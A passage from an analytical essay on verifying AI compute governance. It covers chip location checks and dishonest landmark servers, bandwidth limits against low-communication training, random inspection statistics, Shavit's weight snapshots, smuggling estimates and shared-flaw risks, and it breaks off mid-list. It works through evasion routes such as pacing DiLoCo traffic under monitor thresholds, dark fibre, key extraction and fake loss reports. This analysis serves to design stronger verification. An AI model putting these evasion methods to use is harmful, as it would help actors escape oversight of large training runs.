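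Alternatively, each chip could have an adjustable cap on how many other chips it can communicate with, which only a trusted body such as a regulator could change. An attacker might then try to forge an order to raise the cap.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests letting chips communicate at more than 400 gigabits a second within a pod but only about 1 megabit a second outside it. These limits are meant to make large training runs about 100 times slower while still allowing inference (running a finished model). At the time of the analysis behind that proposal, holding one of the best models in memory took about ten chips, though pods of perhaps 128 would be more efficient. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes fixed sets among the mechanisms for a worldwide pause on large training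 runs.

A fixed set fails if every pod contains a compromised chip that can reach a hidden fast link. The outside limit would then restrict only the uncompromised chips, which could pass their data to the compromised one at full speed. Smaller pods would force an attacker to compromise more chips, but they also make inference less efficient. Connecting 10,000 chips would take 79 compromised chips with pods of 128 chips and 1,000 with pods of ten.

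Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a simpler version of the outside limit on four GPUs in two servers. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. They concluded that a limit of 1 megabyte a second, eight times the limit suggested for fixed sets, would separate the two. Image generation came closest to the limit, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model at the start of inference exceeded the limit, so a real scheme would need an exception that owners could not abuse.

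The test was small, and the software that measured the traffic ran on the same machines as the work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially easy to spoof. They left for future work both reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference, and methods that train only a small part of a model.

### Training over slow links

Fixed sets and bandwidth limits depend on large training runs needing fast links, which is less true with low-communication training. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, each group of chips trains separately for many steps before the groups average their changes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it with 500 steps between exchanges, which cut the traffic between their two servers from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the training because the exchanges came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

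I doubt that this result would hold against a patient owner. The monitor raised an alert above 1 megabyte a second or 2 gigabytes an hour. The 100 gigabytes would have stayed within both thresholds if the owner had spread them evenly over 50 hours, provided that training could continue during the exchanges. Training a frontier model would require sending far more data than training this 8-billion-parameter model, so the limits would slow it down much more.

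The groups rarely need to communicate. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the developers of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the Internet, synchronised their machines only once every 38 minutes. An owner could lengthen the interval further to disguise the pattern, which would make it easier to split one large run into several that each appear to fall below a legal threshold.

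*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers clusters too small to attract monitoring. It uses a simulator to estimate that DiLoCo-based training could exceed 10^25 FLOP with the equivalent of at most 16 H100s at each site and less than 40 megabits a second of traffic. The average American household has a download speed of 310 megabits a second and an upload speed of 57. Capping home connections far below these speeds would be politically unacceptable. Most Internet traffic is also encrypted, so a monitor could see only how much data moved and where it went.

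The limit of 1 megabit a second suggested for fixed sets is about one-fortieth of the traffic in that estimate, so it could still obstruct such a run. But DiLoCo works with less bandwidth if the groups compress their updates more or exchange them less often. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken cluster limits and workload reports most, because it may be hard to tell how many chips are working together. Licences and location checks apply to each chip separately, so they should be affected less.

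## How many dishonest servers can a chip-location check tolerate?

A location check tests one chip at a time, so a compromised chip elsewhere in the cluster cannot distort it. An attacker can instead take over some of the landmark servers that time the chip's replies, or copy the chip's key.

### Timing a reply

The check takes four steps:

1. A server sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
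3. The server checks the signature and halves the time that passed between sending and receiving.
4. It multiplies that time by the speed of the signal, which gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) works through an example with measured delays. A chip in Tokyo answers a server in Osaka with a one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds, so it must be within 933 km of Osaka. A chip that a Japanese buyer has secretly resold to Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, so it could be anywhere within 4,848 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so only the first result rules it out. The slow reply gives an investigator a reason to look, though it doesn't prove that the chip is in China.

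### Owners can add delay but not remove it

An owner can delay or reroute a chip's reply, which makes the chip seem farther away. The owner can't make the reply arrive early, because the chip can't sign the server's random number before receiving it. The distance an honest server calculates is therefore an upper limit on the chip's actual distance, whatever the owner does.

A slow reply should count as a failure to prove the location, as IAPS recommends. If the servers instead estimated the chip's most likely position, an owner could shift the estimate by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

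A proxy in a permitted country doesn't help the owner, since the signal still has to reach the chip and come back. Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *BFT-PoLoc* with eight devices in Europe and South America that claimed to be in the United States. Without a proxy, the maximum distance from the claimed location consistent with the measurements was at least about 5,000 km for each device. With a proxy, it rose to over 9,000 km in the worst cases.

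However, the upper limit depends on the assumed signal speed. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, the Tokyo chip's 4.665 milliseconds would allow a distance of 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. IAPS doubts that an attacker could gain much this way, because switching between fibre and radio at each end also takes time. Assuming the higher speed would remove this uncertainty, but IAPS found in some trials with real delays that honest chips might then fail the check more than half the time.

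### How many servers must lie

Suppose n servers are near where a chip is meant to be, and the chip passes if at least q of them confirm that it replied in time. If the chip is far away, no honest server will confirm a timely reply. An attacker therefore needs q dishonest servers to forge a location.

As with signing keys, n − q + 1 servers can block confirmation of a chip that is where it should be by refusing to confirm it. With seven servers and a threshold of four, an attacker needs four dishonest servers either to forge a location or to block confirmation of a true one.

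A location check can tolerate any dishonest minority, such as three servers out of seven. Servers that vote tolerate only two out of seven when messages can arrive late. The location check tolerates more because honest landmark servers all measure the same physical fact, while honest voters may split between two sides. Dishonest landmark servers therefore have to supply every false confirmation themselves.

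Slow connections and nearby borders both reduce these numbers. An honest server with a slow connection to the chip counts as silent, so with seven servers, a threshold of five and two slow connections, a single refusal blocks an honest chip. The Russian exclave of Kaliningrad is about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, so honest servers around Gdansk that accept any chip within 200 km will confirm one in Kaliningrad. If h honest servers have distance limits that reach the chip's real position, the attacker needs only q − h dishonest ones.

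### BFT-PoLoc

Sheng and colleagues at the blockchain company Witness Chain designed a protocol for devices to prove their locations to servers that don't trust one another. For each compass direction, every server calculates how far the device could be from its claimed location, and the protocol discards as many of the smallest distances as there might be dishonest servers.

Suppose that up to three of seven servers may lie, and that a chip 1,400 km from Tokyo claims to be in Tokyo. The three dishonest servers report that it is at most 10, 20 and 30 km away. The honest servers report 1,500, 1,700, 2,100 and 2,600 km. After discarding the three smallest figures, the protocol reports 1,500 km, which is a true upper limit. If a fourth server lied and reported 40 km, the protocol would report 40 km.

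Liars can also try to discredit an honest chip by reporting huge distances. If the honest servers report 60, 90, 150 and 400 km and three liars report 10,000 km each, the protocol discards 60, 90 and 150 and returns 400 km, which is less precise but still usable. If a fourth server lied, only three honest figures would remain, and the protocol would discard them all. The protocol therefore needs an honest majority (n ≥ 2f + 1), like the threshold rule.

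The proof assumes that nobody can forge a device's signature and that the share of dishonest servers is below the allowed limit. Sheng and colleagues also assume that the dishonest servers are scattered at random. That assumption suits a network of unrelated operators better than one run by states, whose servers would probably cluster in their own regions. Clustering matters because the protocol uses only servers within 2,000 km of the claimed location. A state with six of the 100 servers in a worldwide network would have a majority if ten servers were in range and all six of its own were among them.

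Sheng and colleagues tested the accuracy using 450 devices from the RIPE Atlas measurement network as stand-ins for honest devices in the United States, and they varied the number of servers.

| Servers | Devices located to within 100 km | Devices located to within 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% | about 80% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% |
| 450 | about 45% | about 95% |

In another test, 206 devices in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba claimed to be in the United States. The uncertainty exceeded 1,000 km in every case, so a limit of 1,000 km caught all the false claims. The same limit also rejected some honest devices, about 5% of them when the check used 450 servers and 20% when it used 22.

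Sheng and colleagues report that allowing for 2% dishonest servers raised the error rate to 12%. They think that allowing for 10% dishonest servers might be acceptable if the protocol ignored one 60-degree sector around each device. Even 10% is far below the theoretical limit of nearly half, because the protocol loses precision whenever it discards a measurement that may have been an honest server's best.

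The test may also overstate how well the protocol works, because it converts delay into distance using speeds observed on the ordinary Internet. An owner who leases dark fibre (unused cable with no other traffic on it) could beat those speeds, and an honest server would then report too short a distance. IAPS estimates that dark fibre from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Sheng and colleagues also tried converting with the theoretical speed of light in fibre, which dark fibre cannot beat, but only 67% of the honest devices then came within the 1,000 km limit, compared with 95% at the observed speeds.

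### The cost of tolerating dishonest servers

IAPS proposes a network of several dozen servers, far fewer than 450. It suggests several landmarks each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from the restricted countries. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, each landmark would cover one major city or subregion. IAPS expects the whole scheme to cost less than $1 million over several years.

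A network with one server per city cannot tolerate any dishonest ones, because whoever controls a city's server can forge or withhold locations for every chip that depends on it. Tolerating three dishonest servers in each city would take seven servers per city. A network covering 40 cities would then need 280 servers, which would cost roughly $2 million to $6 million over three years at IAPS's tentative prices. This is cheap compared with the chips, so cost seems a poor reason to rely on single servers.

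The location of the servers matters more than their number. IAPS warns that China's armed forces could physically attack landmark servers inside China, so seven servers in one Chinese city would offer little more protection than one. A check that a chip is outside China can avoid this risk, because it needs servers only in the permitted countries.

### Copied keys and silent chips

All these limits assume that the chip's private key stays inside the chip. If an attacker extracts the key, an ordinary computer in Tokyo can answer every challenge in time while the chip works in Shanghai. The Tokyo servers would correctly confirm that the holder of the key is nearby, so making all seven servers honest, or adding 100 more, would not reveal that the chip is elsewhere. If each chip has its own key, the attacker must repeat the extraction for each chip.

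*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. The prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. The method would help only if another machine could not imitate the fingerprint within the time limit.

Honest servers also can't locate chips that don't answer, such as chips in a warehouse, in a shipping container or behind an air gap. A smuggled chip can go without answering too, and it will keep working unless its licence depends on the check. IAPS would treat a chip that stops reporting as suspicious, but telling a stolen chip from a faulty one may require a physical inspection.

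### The Chip Security Act

Export controls rely on someone being able to trace where a chip went after its sale, but as Ansari points out, they provide no way to do this. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is an attempt to fill that gap. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

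The committee's text of the Chip Security Act would allow alternatives to location checks, although supporters presented the bill as a mandate for them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that the bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Timed location checks are one of about four options, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would also qualify. ZDNet Korea reports that the department could waive some of the rules if they harmed American competitiveness.

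The bill's supporters have since attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In early December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill. Eastland describes the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so the Commerce Department could apparently still choose a scheme without landmark servers.

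### Nvidia's software

On 30 November 2026, before the law required chip-location checks, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location partly from communication delays.

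TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia Fleet Intelligence uses a program on the customer's server to collect data about the chips and send it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips also supply cryptographic attestation. Nvidia has not said when the requirement for foreign neoclouds takes effect or exactly how it will verify locations during government audits.

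Because all the reports go to one company, this arrangement has the same weakness as a network with a single landmark. Anyone who controlled Nvidia's service could invent or suppress a location. That may be acceptable for American export controls, where the government trusts Nvidia enough to rely on its records, but rival states under a treaty would be unlikely to accept it.

### The dispute over chip tracking

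The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Foster's account is therefore weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia itself uses delay measurements, so it is hard to argue that the basic method is infeasible.

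Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objected more broadly to the original bill. He argued that owners could route location pings through proxies or disable them, that tracking features would give attackers a new target, and that the costs would fall on law-abiding companies while smugglers adapted. The proxy objection holds for methods that trust a device's Internet address, but not for timed replies, which a proxy only slows down. Owners can disable the checks, but supporters, for example in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, claim only that the checks would help regulators direct scarce investigators to suspicious chips, which would include any chip that stops replying.

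The security objection applies more strongly to GPS receivers and remote off-switches than to a chip that answers a few known servers. Still, a database of every advanced chip's location would be valuable to a thief or a foreign military, whichever method produced it.

Hoefer's best point is that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A GPU in Singapore could serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and honest landmark servers would report the same location for both. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department addressed that loophole separately in November 2026, with an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Enforcing that rule depends on knowing who the data centres' customers are, which timing measurements cannot reveal.

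## How many chips must be compromised to break a compute limit, and would inspection find them?

A location check can flag a single chip that has gone missing, but whether one missing chip matters depends on what the attacker wants it for. Aarne and Petrie think that copying a powerful model out of the governed network may take only one compromised device. A large model occupies many chips at once, but a compromised member of the cluster could collect the other parts over its network links. Fine-tuning a model (adjusting it with a little extra training) or running it in a forbidden way takes a few devices. Training a new model past a compute limit takes a large number, which simple division can estimate:

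chips = operations ÷ (speed × use × time)

Speed is the chip's peak number of operations per second, use is the share of that peak that the training run achieves, and time is the length of the run in seconds. An Nvidia H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. If training achieves 40% of the 16-bit peak, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need about 32,000 chips.

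An attacker willing to wait a year would need only about 7,900 chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk, would need 3,200 chips for 90 days. These figures assume that the attacker must compromise every chip that does forbidden work, so a successful bridge device could greatly reduce them.

### Compared with the world's stock

In May 2026, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) estimated the world's AI computing power as equivalent to around 20 million H100s. The 32,000 chips would be 0.16% of that. A third of the stock, the share that matters for voting networks, would be 6.7 million chips, more than 200 times as many.

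The share is probably smaller by now. According to *AI chips*, a data page from the research institute Epoch AI, the world's computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the stock would have reached about 32 million H100-equivalents by late November 2026, and the forbidden run would need 0.1% of it. This figure assumes a network in which all of these chips are governed, but few of them are.

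The number of chips needed would also fall, to about 11,000, if each were three times as fast as an H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. A limit stated in FLOP does not adjust for this, so a government trying to hold back a particular ability would have to keep lowering the limit.

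*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty with a much lower limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run, which about 320 H100-equivalents could reach in 90 days. The treaty would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. One group of 16 would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but 20 groups could reach it in 90 days if they trained together over slow links without losing much efficiency.

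### The chance of picking a compromised chip

The more chips an attacker has to compromise, the easier it is for random inspection to find one. Suppose that inspectors select each chip in the network with probability p. A single compromised chip escapes selection with probability 1 − p, so m compromised chips all escape with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance that inspectors select at least one of them is therefore

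1 − (1 − p)^m.

Aarne and Petrie apply this formula to the factory. They suggest extensively testing about one in 1,000 finished devices, including feeding each one unexpected inputs, checking that it disables itself when someone tampers with it, and imaging the chip to compare it with the published design. If an attacker had slipped 1,000 backdoored devices into production, the probability that testers would select at least one is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. Their 63% figure for catching the batch is correct, but their footnote mislabels the expression as the probability of selecting none, which is 37%.

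To have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of 32,000 compromised chips, inspectors need to check about one chip in 10,700. As a rule of thumb, the sample should contain three compromised chips on average. Checking one chip in 10,000 raises the chance to 96% and would take 2,000 inspections in a network of 20 million chips.

| Attacker's aim | Compromised chips | Share to inspect for a 95% chance | Inspections among 20 million chips |
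|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a model | 1 | 95% | 19 million |
| Fine-tune a model (illustrative number) | 10 | 26% | 5.2 million |
| Train with 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | 320 | 1 in 107 | 186,000 |
| Train with 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 3,200 | 1 in 1,070 | 19,000 |
| Train with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | 1 in 10,700 | 1,900 |

Random inspection can therefore guard against a very large training run with little effort, but it is almost useless against model theft. Theft is also harder to remedy. Inspectors who find a tampered chip halfway through a training run can stop the run, but copies of a stolen model can run on hardware they don't know about.

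### When inspectors miss the tampering

The formula assumes that an inspector who examines a tampered chip always notices the tampering. If inspectors notice only with probability d, the chance of catching at least one of m tampered chips falls to 1 − (1 − pd)^m. With 32,000 tampered chips and one in 10,000 chips inspected, that chance is 96% if inspectors always notice, 80% if they notice half the time and 27% if they notice one time in ten. Inspecting ten times as many chips would raise the last figure to 96%.

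For chip enclosures, d is probably the least certain number in the calculation. Petrie and Aarne cite *Efficacy of Tamper-Indicating Devices*, a study of seals by Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco. But even good data on existing seals would be only a rough guide to an enclosure that nobody has finished designing, especially if the attacker is a state that can practise on its own chips for years.

More inspections help only if inspectors' mistakes are independent of one another. If an attacker finds a way to open and reseal enclosures that the standard test cannot detect, all 32,000 chips will pass, however many are inspected. If there is a 30% chance that the attacker has such a method, the chance of detection cannot exceed 70%, even if inspectors examine every chip. To raise that maximum, inspectors would have to vary their tests, for instance by dismantling some of the selected chips instead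 of only looking at the seals.

An owner can also show inspectors fake equipment. In March 2026, American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues, who allegedly diverted Nvidia servers to China. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, reports that they are accused of using dummy equipment to pass audits. This could fool an inspector who only counts boxes. It is harder to fool one who picks a serial number from the register and asks to see that chip, provided the chip itself confirms its identity.

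### Chips that the owner says are lost

Few companies could lose 32,000 chips without attracting attention, but a company could tamper with that many and report as lost only the ones inspectors ask to see. If inspectors check one chip in 10,000, they will ask for about three of the 32,000. If 1% of all chips really are missing or broken, about 20 of the 2,000 chips that inspectors select worldwide will be unavailable for innocent reasons, and three more will hardly stand out.

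Inspection rules can prevent this by requiring owners to report losses when they happen, before they know which chips the inspectors will select, and by counting any chip that goes missing after selection as tampered with. An owner with a million chips who wanted to hide 32,000 would then have to report 3.2% of its chips lost before the selection.

Aarne and Petrie propose further measures against falsely reported losses. Owners would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that a chip reported as broken could not keep working elsewhere. Each device would log when it was on or off, and the owner would have to explain any gaps, because an attacker would probably switch a chip off to open it. Tamper-resistant cameras could also watch the racks, as long as the pictures did not reveal what the cluster was computing. The logs are the weakest measure, since an attacker who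 controls the guarantee processor may be able to rewrite them.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

A scheme from 2023 gives inspectors something to look for besides tampering. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that the firmware of each AI chip occasionally record what the chip is training. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) It would work as follows:

1. At random moments, the firmware copies the part of the model's weights (its learned numbers) that is in the chip's memory, and stores a hash of the copy. The moments must be random, or the owner could swap in fake weights just beforehand.
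2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check each one's serial number, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner must produce a transcript that would have led to those weights. The inspectors then check whether that run broke the rules.

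An owner would have to tamper with the chip to disable the recording, and the inspectors might notice. Shavit assumes that anyone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security, and relies on the damage being hard to hide. The inspections could take place at a neutral site if the owner did not want inspectors in the data centre.

Shavit's formula for the number of inspections follows the same logic as the one above, but allows for chips that took part in the run and recorded nothing in time. If chips record a snapshot every ten days on average, about 5% would record nothing in a month. A 90% chance of detection then requires about 2.4 × (chips in the stock ÷ chips in the forbidden run) inspections, spread over the length of the run. For a stock of ten million H100s, that is about 6,000 inspections for a year-long run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, 77,000 for a run of about 10^25 FLOP,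 and 2.4 million for one the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP).

Shavit also shows that an attacker gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Suppose that inspectors check one chip in 10,000 every 90 days. An attacker who uses 32,000 chips for 90 days faces one round of inspections, and one who uses 7,900 for a year faces about four, but both have a 96% chance of having at least one chip selected. In Shavit's analysis, stretching out the run raises the chance of evasion by less than 5%.

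For a larger stock, Shavit estimated the staff needed to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. The estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors at 1,000 chips each, compared with the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Ten million such chips equal 30 million H100s, roughly what the growth rate above implies for late 2026, so the world may already have that many.

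Under the table's assumptions, the same run would require only about 76,000 inspections a year. Most of the difference arises because Shavit assumes the attacker uses the chips at full speed and so needs fewer of them. Inspectors should plan for the larger figure, because otherwise an attacker who worked more efficiently than they expected would be more likely to escape detection.

Two features of the scheme favour the attacker. A snapshot proves a violation only if the run had already passed the limit when the chip recorded it, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. To compensate, inspectors could set their own threshold at half the legal one. Owners could also pool their chips. If ten companies each contributed 3,200 chips and inspectors checked one chip in 10,000 at only one company, they would have a 27% chance of selecting a chip from the run. Shavit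 proposes treating the whole world as one owner and sampling from all its chips, which is practical only for the largest runs.

### Later proposals for treaties

Later proposals rely less on samples and more on continuous access. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors count the existing chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The paper argues for tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because a state could spread 100,000 H100s over 20 sites of 5,000, each small enough to hide, and might accept a 30% higher cost to conceal them.

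The same study describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre documents what its chips have done until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so it would have to account for at least 92% of them. If ten such data centres might be working together, each would have to account for more than 99%. This would be far more intrusive than random inspection, because inspectors would have to check nearly everything the chips did.

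Scher and colleagues would also give inspectors continuous physical access to monitored facilities until chips have tamper-resistant mechanisms that can replace some of the inspections. Continuous access fits their low limit, because catching a run of 10^24 FLOP by random inspection alone would take 186,000 inspections every 90 days under the table's assumptions, or about 740 inspectors at Shavit's rate of work.

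### The cost of breaking each chip

Inspection deters attackers who need to hide. Against a government that breaks a treaty openly, the defence is the time and money needed to compromise each chip. Petrie and Aarne think that whether an attack can spread to many chips depends on how often it succeeds, how much equipment it needs, and how much time and money it takes per chip.

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, so 32,000 would cost about $1 billion. If breaking each chip cost $1,000, the attack would add only 3% to the cost. Time might be the tighter constraint. If a workstation with a skilled operator could open one chip a day, breaking 32,000 in 90 days would take about 360 workstations. If half the attempts triggered the tamper response and destroyed the chip, the attacker would need 64,000 chips, which would cost about $2 billion.

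*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building thousands of security blocks into each chip, which would make the chip harder to compromise. Each block controls a small but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data, and performs it only while it has an allowance left. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, rises when the block accepts a valid licence and falls with each operation. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

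Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. If an attacker has to alter 5,000 blocks one at a time, and each alteration has a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact, the chip survives with a probability of 0.999^5,000, or 0.7%. The attacker would ruin about 150 chips for every one unlocked, and would need 4.8 million chips to obtain 32,000. But if each alteration had a 99.99% chance of leaving the chip intact, 61% of the chips would survive. The protection therefore depends heavily on a success rate that nobody has measured, because the design has not been built.

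The design also assumes that the attacker has to defeat the blocks one by one. A flaw common to all the blocks could let the attacker defeat them at once, which is why the paper suggests mixing several kinds of block in each chip. The design's stated goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. It would do little to stop someone copying a model out of a single licensed chip, because the blocks control whether the chip runs, not where its data goes.

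### Evidence from smuggling

All the inspection figures assume a complete register. If 32,000 chips are missing from it, inspectors cannot select them, however many registered chips they check. The scale of smuggling gives some idea of how many chips might be missing from a register.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. That was about 3% of the world's stock and 20 times the number needed for the 90-day run. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, but even the lower end is nine times the number needed.

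Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip diversion. The first takes the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents reported as diverted or missing in indictments and the press, and adjusts that total upward for undiscovered cases. It assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diversion, with a median of 25%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by the amount each one sells. The medians are 530,000 and 700,000. Some of the same cases inform both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

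Other evidence is consistent with this. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that, in trade records for 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

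Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. With more than a third of the chips missing, an inspector who asked to see ten of the 136,000 at random would have had a 99% chance of picking at least one that was not there. The count did not show where the missing chips had gone, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

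Smuggled chips are an imperfect guide to a governed network. They had no compulsory location checks or expiring licences, both of which would make a stolen chip less useful. Many also went to scattered buyers in small lots, while a forbidden run needs thousands of chips working together. But the smugglers were mostly companies and brokers avoiding one country's export rules, and a state preparing to break a treaty could commit far more money and better specialists.

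## What happens when one flaw compromises many chips at once?

Opening 32,000 enclosures one at a time takes money, workstations and months of skilled work. A flaw in the firmware that all the chips run could spare an attacker most of that expense and work, because the same flaw can be used on every chip. This is a common-cause compromise, which affects many devices together because they share a flaw, a key, a maker or an owner. The limits for voting servers don't protect against it, because f is the number of compromised nodes a network can tolerate and doesn't measure how likely it is that more than f will be compromised.

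### The same average, a very different risk

Suppose 100 servers run PBFT, which can tolerate 33 compromised servers, and each server has a 1% chance of being compromised in any year. If the compromises are independent, the chance that 34 or more servers are compromised in the same year is about 3 in 10^42.

Suppose that all 100 servers run the same software, and that each year there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it. Each server's risk is still 1%, and the average is still one compromised server a year. But the servers are now compromised all at once or not at all, so the network has a 1% chance each year of exceeding its limit. It would probably also have a better record than a network with independent risks, because it would have a 90% chance of going ten years without an incident, while the other network would have at least one server compromised in about 63% of years.

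Even if a shared flaw had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year, it would be about 10^37 times as likely as independent failures to break the network.

Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* that engineers should state how likely a network is to fail as well as how many faults it tolerates. They calculate that if each server has a 1% chance of failing, PBFT breaks down with a probability of 0.06% on four servers and 0.003% on seven. They assume independent faults for simplicity, but note that real faults cluster around software updates and newly discovered vulnerabilities. If there were also a 0.1% chance that a shared flaw made all the servers fail, the probabilities would be about 0.16% and 0.10%. The three extra servers would then reduce the total risk by only a third, although they reduce the risk from independent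 faults by a factor of 17.

Frank and colleagues propose estimating each machine's chance of failure from operating records, as engineers already do for disks. This works better for breakdowns than for attacks, because a state that has found a flaw can wait years before using it. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that no flaw exists.

### What the chips have in common

Governed chips would share at least four things that could bring many of them down together:

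- **Firmware.** Because of expiring licences, nearly all chips would run the same version. A bug in that version would be everywhere.
- **Keys.** Whoever certifies that a chip's key is genuine could certify fake chips in any number. A manufacturer could also keep copies of the private keys it installs.
- **Manufacture.** A backdoor in the design affects every chip, and one added on a single production line affects that line's output.
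- **Ownership.** A company that decides to cheat controls all its chips, and a government can give orders to every company on its territory. Neither needs a technical flaw.

The groups overlap. One chip may run the same firmware as ten million others, come from the same factory as a million, and have the same owner as 50,000. Trusted hardware does not remove the problem, because it is usually mass-produced too. Frank and colleagues observe that Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger and the key-recovery service of the messaging app Signal both rely on hardware such as Intel's SGX or AMD's SEV-SNP. A newly found vulnerability in such hardware, like those behind the attacks on attestation, puts a whole platform at risk.

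### Listing the sets that may fall together

In 1997 Hirt and Maurer replaced the number f with a list of the sets of participants that a cheater might control at the same time. According to *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures*, they extended earlier results with one-third and one-half limits to such lists. The one-third limit becomes the condition that no three sets on the list together contain every participant, and the one-half limit becomes the same condition for two sets. If the list consists of every group of f participants, three groups can cover the network exactly when 3f ≥ n, so the one-third limit is a special case.

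Mizrahi and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Multivalued Consensus*, give a short argument for the three-set condition. Suppose that every server tells every other server whether to keep a chip in the register or delete it. A server accepts a result if the servers that did not report that result form a set on the list, because all of those might be faulty. If server A accepts "keep" and server B accepts "delete", there are three listed sets to consider:

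1. the servers that did not tell A "keep";
2. the servers that did not tell B "delete";
3. the servers that really are faulty.

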